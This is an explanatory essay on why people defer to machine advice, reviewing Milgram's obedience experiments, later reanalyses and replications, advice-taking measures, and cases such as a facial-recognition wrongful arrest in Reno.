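# Why people defer to machine advice, and what revised readings of the obedience experiments imply

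## Milgram's experiments and the measurement of deference to machines

To defer is to act on another's advice or instruction instead of one's own judgement, whether or not that is wise. Patients defer to doctors and passengers to cabin crew, and people now also defer to machines such as face-matching software, diagnostic systems and chatbots. Two bodies of psychological research bear on why. The older one began with Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale University in 1961 and 1962, which tested whether ordinary people would give a stranger painful electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. The newer one measures how far people change an estimate or a decision after receiving advice, often from a computer.

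Richard Jager, a police officer in Reno, Nevada, deferred to facial recognition software when he arrested Jason Killinger on 17 September 2023. Killinger, a long-haul driver for UPS, had gone to the Peppermill casino during a break. The casino's software matched him to a man banned for sleeping on the premises, and put the match at 100%. Our Town Reno's article *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability* reproduces part of the body camera recording, in which Killinger insists "It's not me". Jager allows that Killinger might have a "doppelgänger", then returns to the software's figure and says "our hands are tied". Killinger says he tried to show the officer several identity documents, a pay stub and his vehicle registration. He spent half a day in detention before his fingerprints cleared him.

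Jager compared the photographs himself, including the one on Killinger's driving licence, and concluded that they showed one man with two identities. By his own account, reported in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, he had already made arrests on such matches, possibly hundreds of times, in line with department policy. Other forces have made the same mistake. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* lists Killinger alongside people from Detroit, New York, Phoenix and elsewhere, with cases as recent as August 2025.

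Jager may have believed the match over the man in front of him because he felt that the software and his department were responsible for the decision and any blame for it. He may have seen himself as on the same side as the casino's security staff, who also wanted to keep banned people out. He may have trusted the casino to run a sound system, or found it awkward to release a man already in handcuffs. Or he may have thought that software recognises faces better than police officers do. The first three explanations come from a long dispute over what Milgram's results mean, and the last comes from research on advice. They point to different remedies. If people follow machines because they feel relieved of responsibility, making one person answerable for each decision should help. If they follow because they overestimate the machine's accuracy, telling them its error rate should help more. People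 also ignore machines that are right, so a remedy that only made everyone more suspicious would lead them to reject more good advice as well as more bad advice.

### Milgram's procedure

Milgram (1963) reported the first results in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*. His participants were 40 men aged 20 to 50 from the New Haven area, among them postal clerks, teachers, salesmen, engineers and labourers, who had answered an advertisement or a letter about a study of memory and learning. Each received $4.50 and was told that the money was his for turning up, whatever happened afterwards. At the laboratory he met the Experimenter, a stern man in a grey technician's coat who was really a biology teacher, and a mild-mannered accountant of 47 whom Milgram had trained to pose as a second volunteer.

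The Experimenter explained that scientists knew very little about the effect of punishment on learning, and that the study would compare different people as teachers and learners. The two men drew slips for the roles. Both slips had "Teacher" written on them, so the real participant always became the Teacher and the accountant the Learner. In the next room, the Learner sat in an "electric chair" with straps and an electrode on his wrist. When he asked about the shocks, the Experimenter answered that they could be extremely painful but would cause "no permanent tissue damage".

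The Teacher then sat at a shock generator with 30 switches, from 15 volts to 450 volts in steps of 15. The labels ranged from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". The generator was fake, but each Teacher received a real 45-volt sample shock to convince him that it worked. The Teacher read out word pairs, then read the first word of each pair with four possible partners, and the Learner pressed a button to choose one. For every wrong answer, the Teacher had to announce the voltage, give a shock, and move up one switch for the next. The Learner followed a script with about three wrong answers to each right one, so the voltage climbed quickly.

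In this first version the Learner made no sound until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall. After that he stopped answering. The Experimenter told the Teacher to treat five to ten seconds of silence as a wrong answer and to keep raising the voltage. The Learner pounded again at 315 volts, then made no further sound. In most later versions the Learner also cried out, and in some he mentioned heart trouble.

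When a Teacher hesitated, the Experimenter used four scripted sentences, called prods, always in the same order. He began with "Please continue" or "Please go on". If that failed, he moved to "The experiment requires that you continue", then "It is absolutely essential that you continue", and finally "You have no other choice, you must go on." If the Teacher still refused after the fourth prod, the session ended. The Experimenter restarted the sequence at each new hesitation. Milgram also scripted answers to two likely objections. If the Teacher asked about injury, the Experimenter repeated the assurance about tissue damage. If the Teacher said that the Learner wanted to stop, the Experimenter replied that the Teacher had to go on "whether the learner likes it or not" until the Learner knew all the pairs.

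Of the 40 men, 26 (65%) went on to 450 volts. Nobody stopped before 300 volts. Five refused to go past 300, when the learner began pounding on the wall, four more stopped after 315, and the other five stopped between 330 and 375.

Almost nobody had expected this level of obedience. Milgram had described the set-up to 14 Yale psychology students and asked them how 100 Americans would behave. Their forecasts of full obedience ranged from 0 to 3%, with a mean of 1.2%. Psychiatrists who read a description of the procedure predicted an even lower rate, about one five-hundredth of what Milgram later found in his standard version. Milgram granted that such a situation is hard to convey on paper, but colleagues who knew every detail and watched through a one-way mirror also underestimated how far people would go.

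The men who obeyed were seldom calm. Many sweated, trembled, stuttered or dug their fingernails into their skin, and 14 of the 40 participants had fits of nervous laughter. One observer described a businessman who muttered "Oh God, let's stop it" and then obeyed to the end. The men could have left without losing their money or being punished. An explanation therefore has to cover people who followed instructions while visibly wishing they could stop.

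### What every explanation has to fit

The 65% is the best-known figure from a much larger programme. Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment, most with 40 participants and some with 20, changing one or more features each time. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled the results from the original data sheets in the Yale archive, leaving out two versions in which going to 450 volts meant disobeying the Experimenter. Of the 740 people in the remaining 21 conditions, 323 (43.6%) went to the end, so most participants refused at some point.

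The average matters less than the spread around it.

| What the Teacher faced | Went to 450 volts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Another person works the switch; the participant reads the words | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
| Standard version: Learner in another room, crying out | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Experimenter leaves and can be reached by telephone | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
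| Two fellow Teachers (actors) refuse to go on | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Teacher free to choose the shock level | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |

Descriptions are more reliable than numbers for finding these conditions in other sources. The archive numbers the conditions in the order Milgram ran them, while his 1974 book, *Obedience to Authority*, covers only 18 of them and numbers them differently.

The bottom row of the table shows that almost no participants went far when the choice was theirs, which is evidence that they were not glad of a chance to hurt someone. Milgram drew his participants from much the same population throughout, but changing the situation moved the obedience rate between 2.5% and 92.5%. That range is hard to explain if obedience is a fixed trait of the people he recruited.

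To find out which features of the situation mattered, Haslam and colleagues coded each condition on 14 properties and ran a logistic regression, which estimates how each property shifts the odds of an outcome while holding the others constant. Of the eight properties that made a reliable difference, four concern the Experimenter and the other Teachers, and three concern the relationship between Teacher and Learner. Obedience was higher when the Experimenter explicitly told the Teacher to raise the voltage, and lower when two Experimenters contradicted each other, the Experimenter left the room, or fellow Teachers refused. Obedience was also lower when the Learner was physically closer or was a friend or relative, and higher when someone else pressed the switch.

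The eighth property, the legitimacy of the person in charge, had the opposite of the expected effect. With the other properties held constant, people obeyed an apparent fellow volunteer somewhat more than they obeyed a scientist. Haslam and colleagues suspect that this result is unreliable, and the raw counts suggest a reason. When the Experimenter had put the fellow volunteer in charge of the shock levels, 11 of 20 participants went to the end, compared with 4 of 20 when the volunteer only proposed levels and the participant was free to decline. Explicit direction probably accounts for more of that difference than rank does.

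Several features that textbooks emphasise made no reliable difference to obedience. Women obeyed at the same rate as the men in the first experiment, 26 of 40. When Milgram moved the study from Yale to a shabby office in industrial Bridgeport, 19 of 40 obeyed, a drop that many writers have attributed to the loss of the university's prestige. But when he repeated one Yale condition with the same script and different actors, the count fell from 26 to 20. With groups of 40, the actors or chance alone could account for a difference of that size. Peers lowered obedience much more than they raised it. Two colleagues who refused brought it down to 10%, while two who urged the participant on raised it only to 29 of 40.

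Four of the eight factors (contradictory Experimenters, refusing peers, a friend as Learner, and someone else at the switch) each rest on a single condition, so the regression cannot separate the factor from anything else peculiar to that condition. Haslam and colleagues also point out that their coding leaves out how far participants believed in the set-up, and that on the tapes the Experimenter often went beyond the four prods. Still, features of the Experimenter's side and the Learner's side predicted obedience about equally well, and Haslam and colleagues conclude that an account based on only one of the two must be incomplete.

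One rarely discussed condition comes closer to machine instruction than the others. The Experimenter left the room, and the Teacher heard his recorded instructions. Fifteen of 40 Teachers continued to the highest shock level, fewer than when the Experimenter was in the room but far more than when Teachers chose the level themselves. The participants knew that a scientist had made the recording, so the result is more about deference to an absent human authority than to a machine.

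### Measuring how far people follow advice

Milgram could count how many people reached the last switch, but outside the laboratory it is much harder to tell how much a machine's advice contributed to what someone did. *AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry* (Peterson, 2026) describes three hikers who called for help from Mount Shasta in California and later blamed their poor planning partly on Gemini, Google's chatbot. "I think they kind of turned their brains off," said Nick Meyers, who manages the climbing centre that responded. The hikers had also brought too little food, overrated their fitness and carried on to the summit at 7:30 in the evening. After a helicopter crew took a 16-year-old off a ledge in British Columbia, news stories focused on his use of the chatbot Claude, though he later said he had also consulted Google Maps and a hiking app. Nobody knows what any of them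 would have done without a chatbot, and nobody counts the trips on which a chatbot's advice was sound. Meyers's office expects an average number of rescues for 2026.

Experimenters get round the first difficulty by asking twice. The participant answers a question, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. Researchers call this arrangement a judge-advisor system, with the participant as judge. For questions that have a number as their answer, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

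weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 60 coins, a computer estimates 100, and the person settles on 80. The person has moved 20 of the 40 coins toward the computer's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.5. Keeping to 60 would give 0, and adopting 100 would give 1. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first guess, and negative when someone moves away from the advice. Researchers usually record negative values as zero, which raises the average a little.

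The weight of advice measures how far a person moves toward the advice, but not whether they should have moved. The person in the example should have moved further if the jar holds 100 coins, but should not have moved at all if it holds 60. Judging whether deference was wise requires knowing how good the advice was, which three further terms take into account. Over-reliance is following machine advice that is wrong, or giving it more weight than its accuracy warrants. Under-reliance is rejecting machine advice that is right, or giving it too little weight. Discrimination is the ability to tell right advice from wrong, as distinct from a general readiness to accept or reject it.

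An invented example shows why the last term needs to be kept separate. Two people each answer 100 yes-or-no questions with help from a system that is right 80 times. Anna accepts every piece of advice and gets 80 answers right. Ben accepts 70 of the 80 right answers and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so he also scores 80. But Anna over-relied on the system all 20 times it was wrong and showed no discrimination, while Ben caught half of the errors but also rejected ten right answers. If the system became less accurate, Anna's score would fall by the same amount, and Ben's would fall by less.

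Researchers often fail to separate the two. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance on AI advice and found that 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, which does not distinguish an Anna from a Ben. Trust ratings do not distinguish them either, since people can report great trust in a system merely because it tends to agree with them.

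Agreement is also a problem for the behavioural measures, because when a person's first answer matches the advice, accepting the advice doesn't show whether they examined it. Ten of the 22 experiments therefore concentrate on disagreements, using two measures that other researchers proposed in 2023. The first is how often people switched when they were initially wrong and the machine was right. The second is how often they kept their answer when they were initially right and the machine was wrong. People who do well on both can tell good advice from bad, but those who do well only on the first may just be compliant, and those who do well only on the second may just be stubborn. Twenty of the 22 experiments could use such measures because they recorded a first answer before showing the advice.

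By these definitions, Jager over-relied on the casino's software in September 2023. His hundreds of earlier arrests don't show whether he could tell correct matches from incorrect ones, because nobody has published how many of the matches behind them were correct or how often he rejected one.

### Commands and advice

A command to harm a protesting person differs from advice on a question with a right answer, so research on one can reveal only a limited amount about the other. In an advice experiment, the adviser may well know more than the participant, in which case following the advice is sensible. The Teacher mainly faced a moral question: whether to keep hurting a man who had stopped cooperating. A scientist's knowledge of memory gave him no special authority to answer it.

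The Teachers nevertheless accepted some advice in the ordinary sense, such as the Experimenter's assurance that the shocks would do no lasting damage. Milgram listed that assurance among the likely causes of obedience, along with the Teachers' assumption that the Experimenter understood the purpose of the study even if they did not. He also noted that they had little basis for judging what a psychologist may ask of participants. A Teacher who believed that the pain was brief and the research valuable was partly relying on an expert for facts.

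Milgram's participants were under much greater pressure, though. A computer in a typical advice experiment displays its estimate once and does not respond when the participant ignores it. The Experimenter sat in the room and insisted, up to four times at each refusal. To stop, the Teacher had to openly defy someone he had volunteered to help, with little time to think. A person who doubts a computer's estimate can compromise by moving halfway towards it, but Milgram stressed that his participants could satisfy either the Experimenter or the Learner, never both. The questions in an advice experiment are also usually separate, whereas each shock after the first was only 15 volts stronger than the one before.

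Milgram recorded no first judgement from his participants, so nothing in his data corresponds exactly to the weight of advice. The nearest substitute is a comparison between groups. Of 40 people who were free to choose, 1 went to 450 volts, while 25 of 40 did so under orders in the standard version. That gap gives a rough idea of how much the orders added. His design cannot measure discrimination, because every instruction after the Learner protested was one to refuse. A person who never listened to anybody would have had a perfect record in the laboratory but would do badly with a system that is right four times out of five.

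Many real decisions have features of both designs. Whether Killinger was the banned man was a question of fact, and a good enough face-matching system could have answered it better than a police officer. But Killinger, in handcuffs, said the match was wrong, and department policy, according to Jager, was to act on the match.

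## The classic account: obedience as giving up responsibility

Milgram thought that the people who kept pressing the switches had temporarily stopped regarding their actions as their own. He set out this explanation in *Obedience to Authority* (1974), twelve years after the last experiment. In his results, people who chose the shock level themselves kept it low, while similar people under orders went far higher. Milgram concluded from this contrast that people can function in two ways. In a state of autonomy, a person acts for their own purposes and checks their conduct against their conscience. In the agentic state, the person feels like the instrument of an authority and does not feel responsible for the act.

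### From autonomy to the agentic state

Milgram derived the two states from an argument about what any organised group needs. He imagined five trams with governors that limit them to 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 miles an hour. If they are coupled into a train, it can go no faster than the slowest tram. People's judgements also vary, so a group whose members all kept full control of their own actions would be held to the pace of its most reluctant member. Groups that could act together had a survival advantage, and Milgram inferred that humans had evolved a mechanism for suspending their own controls, including conscience, when they enter a hierarchy. He admitted that nobody could locate this mechanism in the brain. The argument also doesn't show that people who obey stop feeling responsible, because a soldier can carry out an order and still feel answerable for it.

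Family, school and work prepare people for the switch by rewarding compliance. Milgram then named several immediate conditions that bring it about. The person has to see someone as legitimately in charge, which depends more on position than prestige. People let a theatre usher direct them to a seat, for example. They must also have come under that person's authority. Spectators at a parade don't turn left when a colonel shouts "Left face". People who enter voluntarily feel obliged to obey even when nobody is there to enforce it. Finally, the command has to fit the authority's role. A captain can order a soldier into danger, but can't order him to embrace his girlfriend. The experiment met all these conditions, since the Experimenter ran the laboratory, the participants had volunteered, and shocks made sense in a study of punishment.

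Milgram treated the loss of responsibility as the most far-reaching consequence of the switch. He did not list a belief that the authority will answer for the outcome among the conditions for the switch. People in the agentic state still feel responsible to the authority, and feel pride or shame about how well they do the job, but they don't feel responsible for the actions the authority orders. They also attend closely to the authority, barely notice the victim, and accept the authority's description of what is happening.

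Yet some participants raised the question of responsibility themselves, and the answer seemed to affect what they did. Milgram's article *The Perils of Obedience* (1973) describes an unemployed man of about fifty, whom Milgram called Fred Prozi. After the 180-volt shock, Prozi protested that he was not going to kill the Learner and asked who would take responsibility if anything happened. The Experimenter said he would, and Prozi went on. At 375 volts Prozi stood up, worried by the silence from the next room. He soon asked again whether the Experimenter accepted all responsibility. The Experimenter assured him that he did, and Prozi continued to 450 volts. Gretchen Brandt, a medical technician, stopped at 210 volts and said twice that she did not want to be responsible if anything happened to the Learner. The Experimenter never offered to take responsibility, so nobody knows whether the offer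 would have changed her mind.

Prozi would not have asked his question if he had entirely stopped feeling responsible. Milgram argued that the laboratory produced only a partial agentic state, a "light doze" compared with the deep sleep that a totalitarian government can induce. Participants felt strain because they still held some of their own values, heard the Learner's cries, feared retaliation or a lawsuit, and were being ordered by the Learner to stop. They relieved the strain without refusing by looking away, touching the switch as briefly as they could, stressing the right answer as they read to hint at it, or asking the Experimenter to take responsibility.

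Milgram called the forces on the other side binding factors. Each shock committed the Teacher to the next, because stopping would have meant admitting that the earlier ones were wrong. The Teacher had promised to help, and would have to break that promise to the Experimenter's face, which felt rude. The prospect of defying an authority also caused anxiety, which Milgram traced to a lifetime of learning to respect authority. He summarised the contest in a short formula, in which *B* stands for the binding factors, *s* for strain and *r* for whatever relieves it:

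obedience when *B* > *s* − *r*; disobedience when *B* < *s* − *r*

By this reckoning, the Experimenter's assurances to Prozi raised *r* and so made it easier for him to continue.

Much of the theory's fame comes from its link with the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who reported on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Nazi deportations. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), Arendt rejected the prosecution's picture of a sadistic monster and described someone closer to an uninspired bureaucrat doing his job. Milgram wrote that, after watching hundreds of ordinary people submit, he had concluded that Arendt's idea of the "banality of evil" came closer to the truth than one might dare imagine. He had finished his experiments before her book appeared, so it influenced only how he interpreted them. He went beyond her portrait of one man by proposing a general mechanism through which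 decent people might come to act this way. Milgram acknowledged large differences between the cases. His participants were assured that the shocks would do no lasting harm, whereas the people who ran the death camps knew that they were killing.

### Evidence that orders weaken the sense of responsibility

Milgram's direct evidence for the agentic state came mostly from what participants said afterwards. They often told him they would not have given the shocks if it had been up to them. According to the British Psychological Society, Hollander and Turowetz later listened to recorded interviews with 46 obedient participants, and just under 60% of them said at least once that they had been following instructions. An even more common explanation was that the Learner had not really been harmed.

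In the condition where someone else worked the switch, participants said that the responsibility belonged to the man who pressed it. He was apparently another volunteer, which suggests that people can give up responsibility without an authority to take it.

Anyone who has just hurt a stranger has a motive to say "I was only following orders", whether or not it felt that way at the time. In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016) looked for a measure less open to this kind of excuse. They seated female students face to face in pairs, one as the agent and the other as the "victim", and had them swap roles halfway through. On each of 60 trials, the agent pressed one of two keys. In one group, the first key took five pence from her partner. In the other, it gave the partner a real, painful shock and earned the agent five pence. The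 second key had none of these effects. In the free-choice condition, the agent decided which key to press while the experimenter looked elsewhere. In the coercive condition, the experimenter stood beside her and told her which to press.

A tone followed every key press after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds, and the agent estimated the delay. Earlier research had found that people judge this delay to be shorter when they move their finger deliberately than when someone else moves it. A longer estimate therefore counts as a sign of a weaker sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. Participants are unlikely to know which estimate would make them look less guilty.

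The average estimate was 370 milliseconds when participants chose freely and 437 when they acted on orders. In a second experiment, with 20 women and shocks only, the averages were 366 and 424.5. Estimates under orders did not differ reliably from those in a control condition where the experimenter pushed the participant's finger down on the key. Caspar and colleagues also asked the women in the second experiment to rate how responsible they had felt, from 0 to 100. The average rating fell from 87 for free choices to 35 under orders, and was 18 when the experimenter moved the finger.

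In the first experiment the free-choice trials always came before the coercive ones, so fatigue or practice may have contributed to the difference. In the second, Caspar and colleagues varied the order between participants and still found a difference of similar size. Caspar's group found it again in later studies, including *Only giving orders?* (2018) and *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (2020). In the latter, its size differed between junior cadets and civilian students. It is less certain what the time estimates measure. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* (2024) cites research suggesting that the perceived interval shrinks whenever people see one event as causing another, even without an intentional act. *The sense of agency in near and far space* (2026) calls it a misinterpretation to treat this shrinking as a measure of agency. This dispute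 does not affect the responsibility ratings, but they have the weakness that the time estimates were meant to avoid.

These results also leave larger parts of Milgram's theory unsupported. Participants' time estimates lengthened under orders whether the experimenter told them to harm their partner or to spare her. Participants who chose freely gave shocks on about 31 of 60 trials, and the experimenter ordered 30 in the coercive condition. Orders changed how acting felt, but the experiment can't show that this change led anyone to do something they would otherwise have refused. McCauley (2025), in *The Psychology of a New Obedience Paradigm*, adds that Caspar never measured how responsible participants held the experimenter to be. Caspar's research therefore shows responsibility falling in the person who obeys, but not passing to the person who commands. In *Only giving orders?*, commanders'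 time estimates did not differ between the free-choice and coercive conditions, so by this measure they had not gained the agency that their subordinates lost.

### Giving the Teacher something to answer for

A better test would make people feel more responsible and then check whether they obey less. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) came close to this in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*. They pointed out that Milgram's "Teacher" never taught the Learner, but only tested him and punished his mistakes, as an examiner might. Someone who had taught the Learner should feel partly to blame for those mistakes, and so be less likely to enter the agentic state.

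Grzyb and Dolinski recruited 80 adults in Poland through an advertisement, 20 men and 20 women for each of two conditions, and paid them 100 zlotys. An actor aged about 50 played the professor, and one aged about 30 played the Learner. The Learner had to memorise eight pairs of syllables, answering "BO" to "BA", for example. In the examiner condition, he studied them alone for eight minutes. In the teacher condition, the participant taught him for about eight minutes, and he improved until he answered quickly and without errors.

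The rest of the session was the same for everyone. The participant tested the Learner from the next room and gave a stronger shock after each mistake, while the Learner grunted and later cried out in pain. For ethical reasons, Grzyb and Dolinski told participants at least three times that they could withdraw and keep the money. They stopped the session after the tenth switch (150 volts) and left out the Learner's demand to be released.

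In the examiner condition 36 of 40 participants (90%) pressed all ten switches, compared with 31 of 40 (77.5%) in the teacher condition. The difference is in the predicted direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.130). The odds of refusing were 2.6 times as high in the teacher condition, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.73 to 9.32, so the data are compatible with anything from odds about a quarter lower to odds about nine times as high. Grzyb and Dolinski also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. These favoured no difference by about 7 to 1 for whether people completed the series and 2.3 to 1 for the last switch they pressed.

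The clearer result was that the experimenter, who used the same four prods as Milgram, needed them significantly more often with participants who had taught the Learner (median 0.5) than with those who had only tested him (median 0; p = 0.025). Teaching seems to have made people more hesitant, but there is no clear evidence that it made them less obedient. Grzyb and Dolinski's statement that a few minutes of teaching "tremendously influenced" what participants did later is too strong for these numbers.

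Grzyb and Dolinski argue that hesitation would have turned into refusal if the shocks had continued, since the people who needed prodding in Milgram's experiments were the most likely to stop later. That is plausible, but they did not ask participants how responsible they felt, so the hesitation may have had another cause. Participants who taught the Learner before the test had spent eight minutes cooperating with him and may simply have liked him more. They had also heard him answer perfectly, which may have made his later mistakes seem a poor reason for hurting him. In response to the first explanation, Grzyb and Dolinski say that participants in other experiments filled in questionnaires alongside the Learner, and even chatted with him, without becoming less obedient. They accept that settling the question requires a further condition, in which the pair do a puzzle together before the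 test.

### Objections to the theory

Obedience in Milgram's laboratory ranged from 0%, when two experimenters disagreed, to 92.5%, when someone else worked the switch. It should not have varied this much if a legitimate authority is enough to put people into the agentic state. McCauley argues that the theory also cannot explain why some people refused in the same situation in which others obeyed. He reports that most psychologists never took the theory seriously.

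Milgram defended his account by arguing that the agentic state makes obedience likely, while strain and binding factors determine whether a person obeys. Bringing the Learner into the room adds strain, and removing the Experimenter weakens the binding factors. When two experimenters of equal status disagreed, participants no longer had a single authority to obey, and none gave a shock beyond the point of disagreement. Milgram gave seven reasons why obedience fell when fellow Teachers refused to continue, one of which was that the remaining participant became the only one responsible for the shocks.

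These explanations are sensible, but Milgram never measured strain or binding factors separately from obedience, so any obedience rate could be explained afterwards by saying that one had outweighed the other. The agentic state also explains little. Some Teachers who received their orders by telephone gave weaker shocks than they reported. They had evidently kept their own view of what was right and were avoiding an argument.

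Another objection concerns when people refused. Packer (2008), in *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, combined data from eight of the experiments and found that refusals were most common at 150 volts, where the Learner first asked to be let out. This was also the only voltage at which conditions with more refusals had lower obedience overall. Refusals did not rise as the Learner's expressions of pain grew more desperate. Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, reports that 79% of those who went past 150 volts continued to the end.

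This is awkward for a theory in which the Teacher hardly hears the Learner. People who stopped at 150 volts had clearly heard him, and seem to have treated his request as itself a reason to stop. Brandt, who stopped a little later, told the Experimenter to ask the Learner whether he wanted to get out, because it was "his free will". A defender of the theory can point out that Milgram listed the Learner's contrary instructions as a source of strain, even for a Teacher with no values of his own. The request at 150 volts is the first such instruction, so a jump in refusals there is consistent with the theory. The lack of an effect from pain is less consistent with it, since Milgram also listed the Learner's cries as a cause of strain. The 150-volt pattern also limits what Grzyb and Dolinski could find, because their Learner never made the request and their sessions ended at the voltage where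 it would have come.

Milgram's own data on responsibility pose the most direct challenge. After the session, he asked participants to divide responsibility for the Learner's suffering by percentage among the Experimenter, themselves and the Learner. If the theory is right, obedient participants should have assigned most of it to the Experimenter. Grzyb and Dolinski report that these participants gave him only slightly more than they gave themselves. Participants who had refused held themselves mainly responsible.

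Grzyb and Dolinski reply that the ratings were collected too late. People who have just learned how far they went may blame themselves in a way they did not while the Experimenter was urging them on. That may be true, but the same doubt applies to much of the evidence for the theory. Participants who said they were only doing what they were told said so afterwards, and the women in Caspar's experiment who rated their responsibility at 35 also did so afterwards. Later feelings may overstate or understate the responsibility people felt at the time, and nobody asked Milgram's Teachers about responsibility while they were at the switches. This leaves a weaker claim than Milgram's, that people under orders feel less responsible than people who choose, though often still partly to blame. Supporters of the identification account rely heavily on a separate objection, that the fourth prod, the bluntest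 order, failed.

### What the theory predicts about machines

Milgram thought modern societies train people to obey impersonal authorities, responding to a uniform or a title more than to a person they know. He also thought the appearance of authority was usually enough to make people obey. A machine might therefore count as an authority if people believed it had a recognised place in the chain of command. The theory predicts that nurses would defer more to a triage system their hospital had officially adopted than to the same software on a colleague's phone, even if they believed both to be equally accurate. It also predicts that they would defer less when the system acted outside its role, for example by giving an opinion on staff discipline.

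Deference should also rise when people can pass on responsibility. Although a machine cannot be held responsible for a mistake, its maker can, as can an employer who told staff to use it. People should follow its output more readily when a policy protects those who comply, and less readily when they must sign for the decision. People who only enter the data or pass on the result should object least, like the participants who read out the words while someone else gave the shocks. Because people in the agentic state stop judging the content of instructions, they should be more willing to accept both right and wrong advice, and worse at telling them apart.

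However, Milgram considered a command necessary, and he distinguished it from a request by its insistence that the person act. Machine advice, such as a chatbot's suggestion, usually lacks that insistence. In Reno, by Jager's account, it came from department policy. His remark that "our hands are tied" sounds like a man in the agentic state, but he had also judged the photographs himself. Milgram's theory implies that he would have hesitated longer if the department had told him he would answer personally for a false arrest, even with the same opinion of the software.

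## The identification account: obedience as support for a shared cause

Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam, two social psychologists, think that many of Milgram's participants went to 450 volts because they believed it was the right thing to do. They call this engaged followership: people follow harmful instructions because they identify with the authority's cause, and not because someone orders them to. To identify with a person, group or cause is to see oneself as belonging with it and sharing its aims. Milgram's Teachers had volunteered to help with research on learning. Those who finished may have hated giving the shocks, but on this account they thought the research was worth it. (Alexander Haslam is a different person from Nick Haslam, who led the *Meta-Milgram* analysis.)

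### Two voices in the laboratory

Reicher and Haslam (2013), in *Towards a 'Science of Movement'*, object that Milgram's theory leaves out the Learner. The Experimenter urges the Teacher to continue, the Learner begs him to stop, and the Teacher has obligations to both. He follows whichever man he identifies with more. He will accept the Experimenter's view of what should happen next if he sees himself as a contributor to science, which the Experimenter represents, and the Learner's if he sees himself as an ordinary member of the community.

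The idea comes from social identity theory, which Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s. People think of themselves sometimes as individuals and sometimes as members of a group, such as Catholics or supporters of a team, and the people around them affect which membership matters at the time. A Teacher who shares a room with the Experimenter, while the Learner sits behind a wall, should therefore feel closer to the Experimenter than a Teacher who sits beside the Learner does. This would explain why obedience varied so much between Milgram's conditions.

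The identification account would also explain why participants sweated and trembled. A Teacher who cared only about the Experimenter's wishes should have been calm, but one who identified with both the Experimenter and the Learner would feel torn. Grzyb and Dolinski count the participants' stress and hesitation as evidence against engaged followership, since committed followers should not need prodding. This objection does not apply to the theory as Reicher and Haslam state it, because they expect anyone who listens to both men to feel conflict.

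Some evidence suggests that the Learner's voice reduced obedience, though his words made less difference than Milgram's pilot sessions imply. In those sessions he made no sound, and every participant continued to the maximum shock. When he could be heard, about as many participants went to the end whether he only pounded on the wall or cried out and demanded to be released.

Reicher and Haslam also point out how hard Milgram worked to win his participants over. He rejected his young research assistant, Alan Elms, for the part of Experimenter because Elms lacked authority, and chose a Learner he described as "mild and submissive; not at all academic". The briefing compared the shocks to spanking a child to help it learn. Reicher and Haslam argue that Milgram would not have needed any of this if people obeyed authority automatically. However, Milgram's own theory requires participants to accept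 the authority as legitimate, so he needed a convincing scientist on either account.

The two sides also disagree about Eichmann. *Shock Treatment* (Haslam, Reicher and Millard, 2015) cites historians who reject Arendt's portrait of an unthinking bureaucrat. They argue that Nazi officials knew what they were doing, believed in it and looked for better ways to do it. If so, Eichmann was an engaged follower, but evidence about the Holocaust can't establish why Milgram's volunteers in New Haven pressed switches for an hour.

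### Estimates of identification in 15 conditions

Milgram never measured identification, so Reicher, Haslam and Smith (2012), in *Working Toward the Experimenter*, asked other people to estimate it. Academic social psychologists and psychology students read Milgram's descriptions of 15 conditions, imagined themselves as the participant in each one, and judged how far they would have identified with the Experimenter and with the Learner. Milgram had recorded more obedience in conditions where these raters expected to identify more with the Experimenter, and less where they expected to identify more with the Learner. The difference between the two estimates predicted obedience better than either did alone.

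All three correlations were strong, but they are weak evidence about what Milgram's participants felt. The social psychologists presumably knew many of his results already, which may have influenced their ratings. Other theories can also use the same differences between conditions to explain obedience equally well. For example, raters will expect to identify more with a Learner who sits beside them, but his closeness also makes his pain harder to ignore. Reicher and Haslam themselves call the evidence circumstantial.

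Grzyb and Dolinski found a more specific problem in the ratings. In the new baseline condition, in which the Learner complains of heart trouble, the expert raters expected participants to identify more with the Learner than with the Experimenter. The theory therefore predicts that most participants would refuse, but 26 of 40 (65%) obeyed fully. Grzyb and Dolinski give the figure as 62.5%, which comes from an earlier version without the heart complaint. The correct figure makes their objection slightly stronger.

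A defender could reply that the ratings are good enough to rank the conditions but not to compare the two scales, since a 5 for the Learner need not mean the same as a 5 for the Experimenter. The defender could then keep the correlation, but would have to give up the simple rule that people follow the voice they identify with more.

### Why the fourth prod failed

Reicher and Haslam emphasize how hesitant participants responded to the experimenter's prods. The first, "Please continue", is a request, and the next two justify continuing as necessary for the experiment. Only the fourth, "You have no other choice, you must go on", is plainly an order, and it almost never worked. One of Milgram's participants answered "Yes I do have a choice" and stopped. In Burger's replication, everyone who heard the fourth prod refused.

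The plainest order failed, though it should have been the most effective if obedient people had become instruments of an authority. Reicher and Haslam argue that it failed because it ended the partnership between the Experimenter and the Teacher. An appeal to the needs of the research treats the Teacher as someone who shares its aims, while an order sets the Experimenter's will against the Teacher's. Reicher had seen something similar in his research on crowds, where conflict often began when the police tried to impose their priorities on people.

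Milgram's script weakens this evidence. Participants heard the fourth prod only after resisting the first three, so a polite request in its place might have failed just as often.

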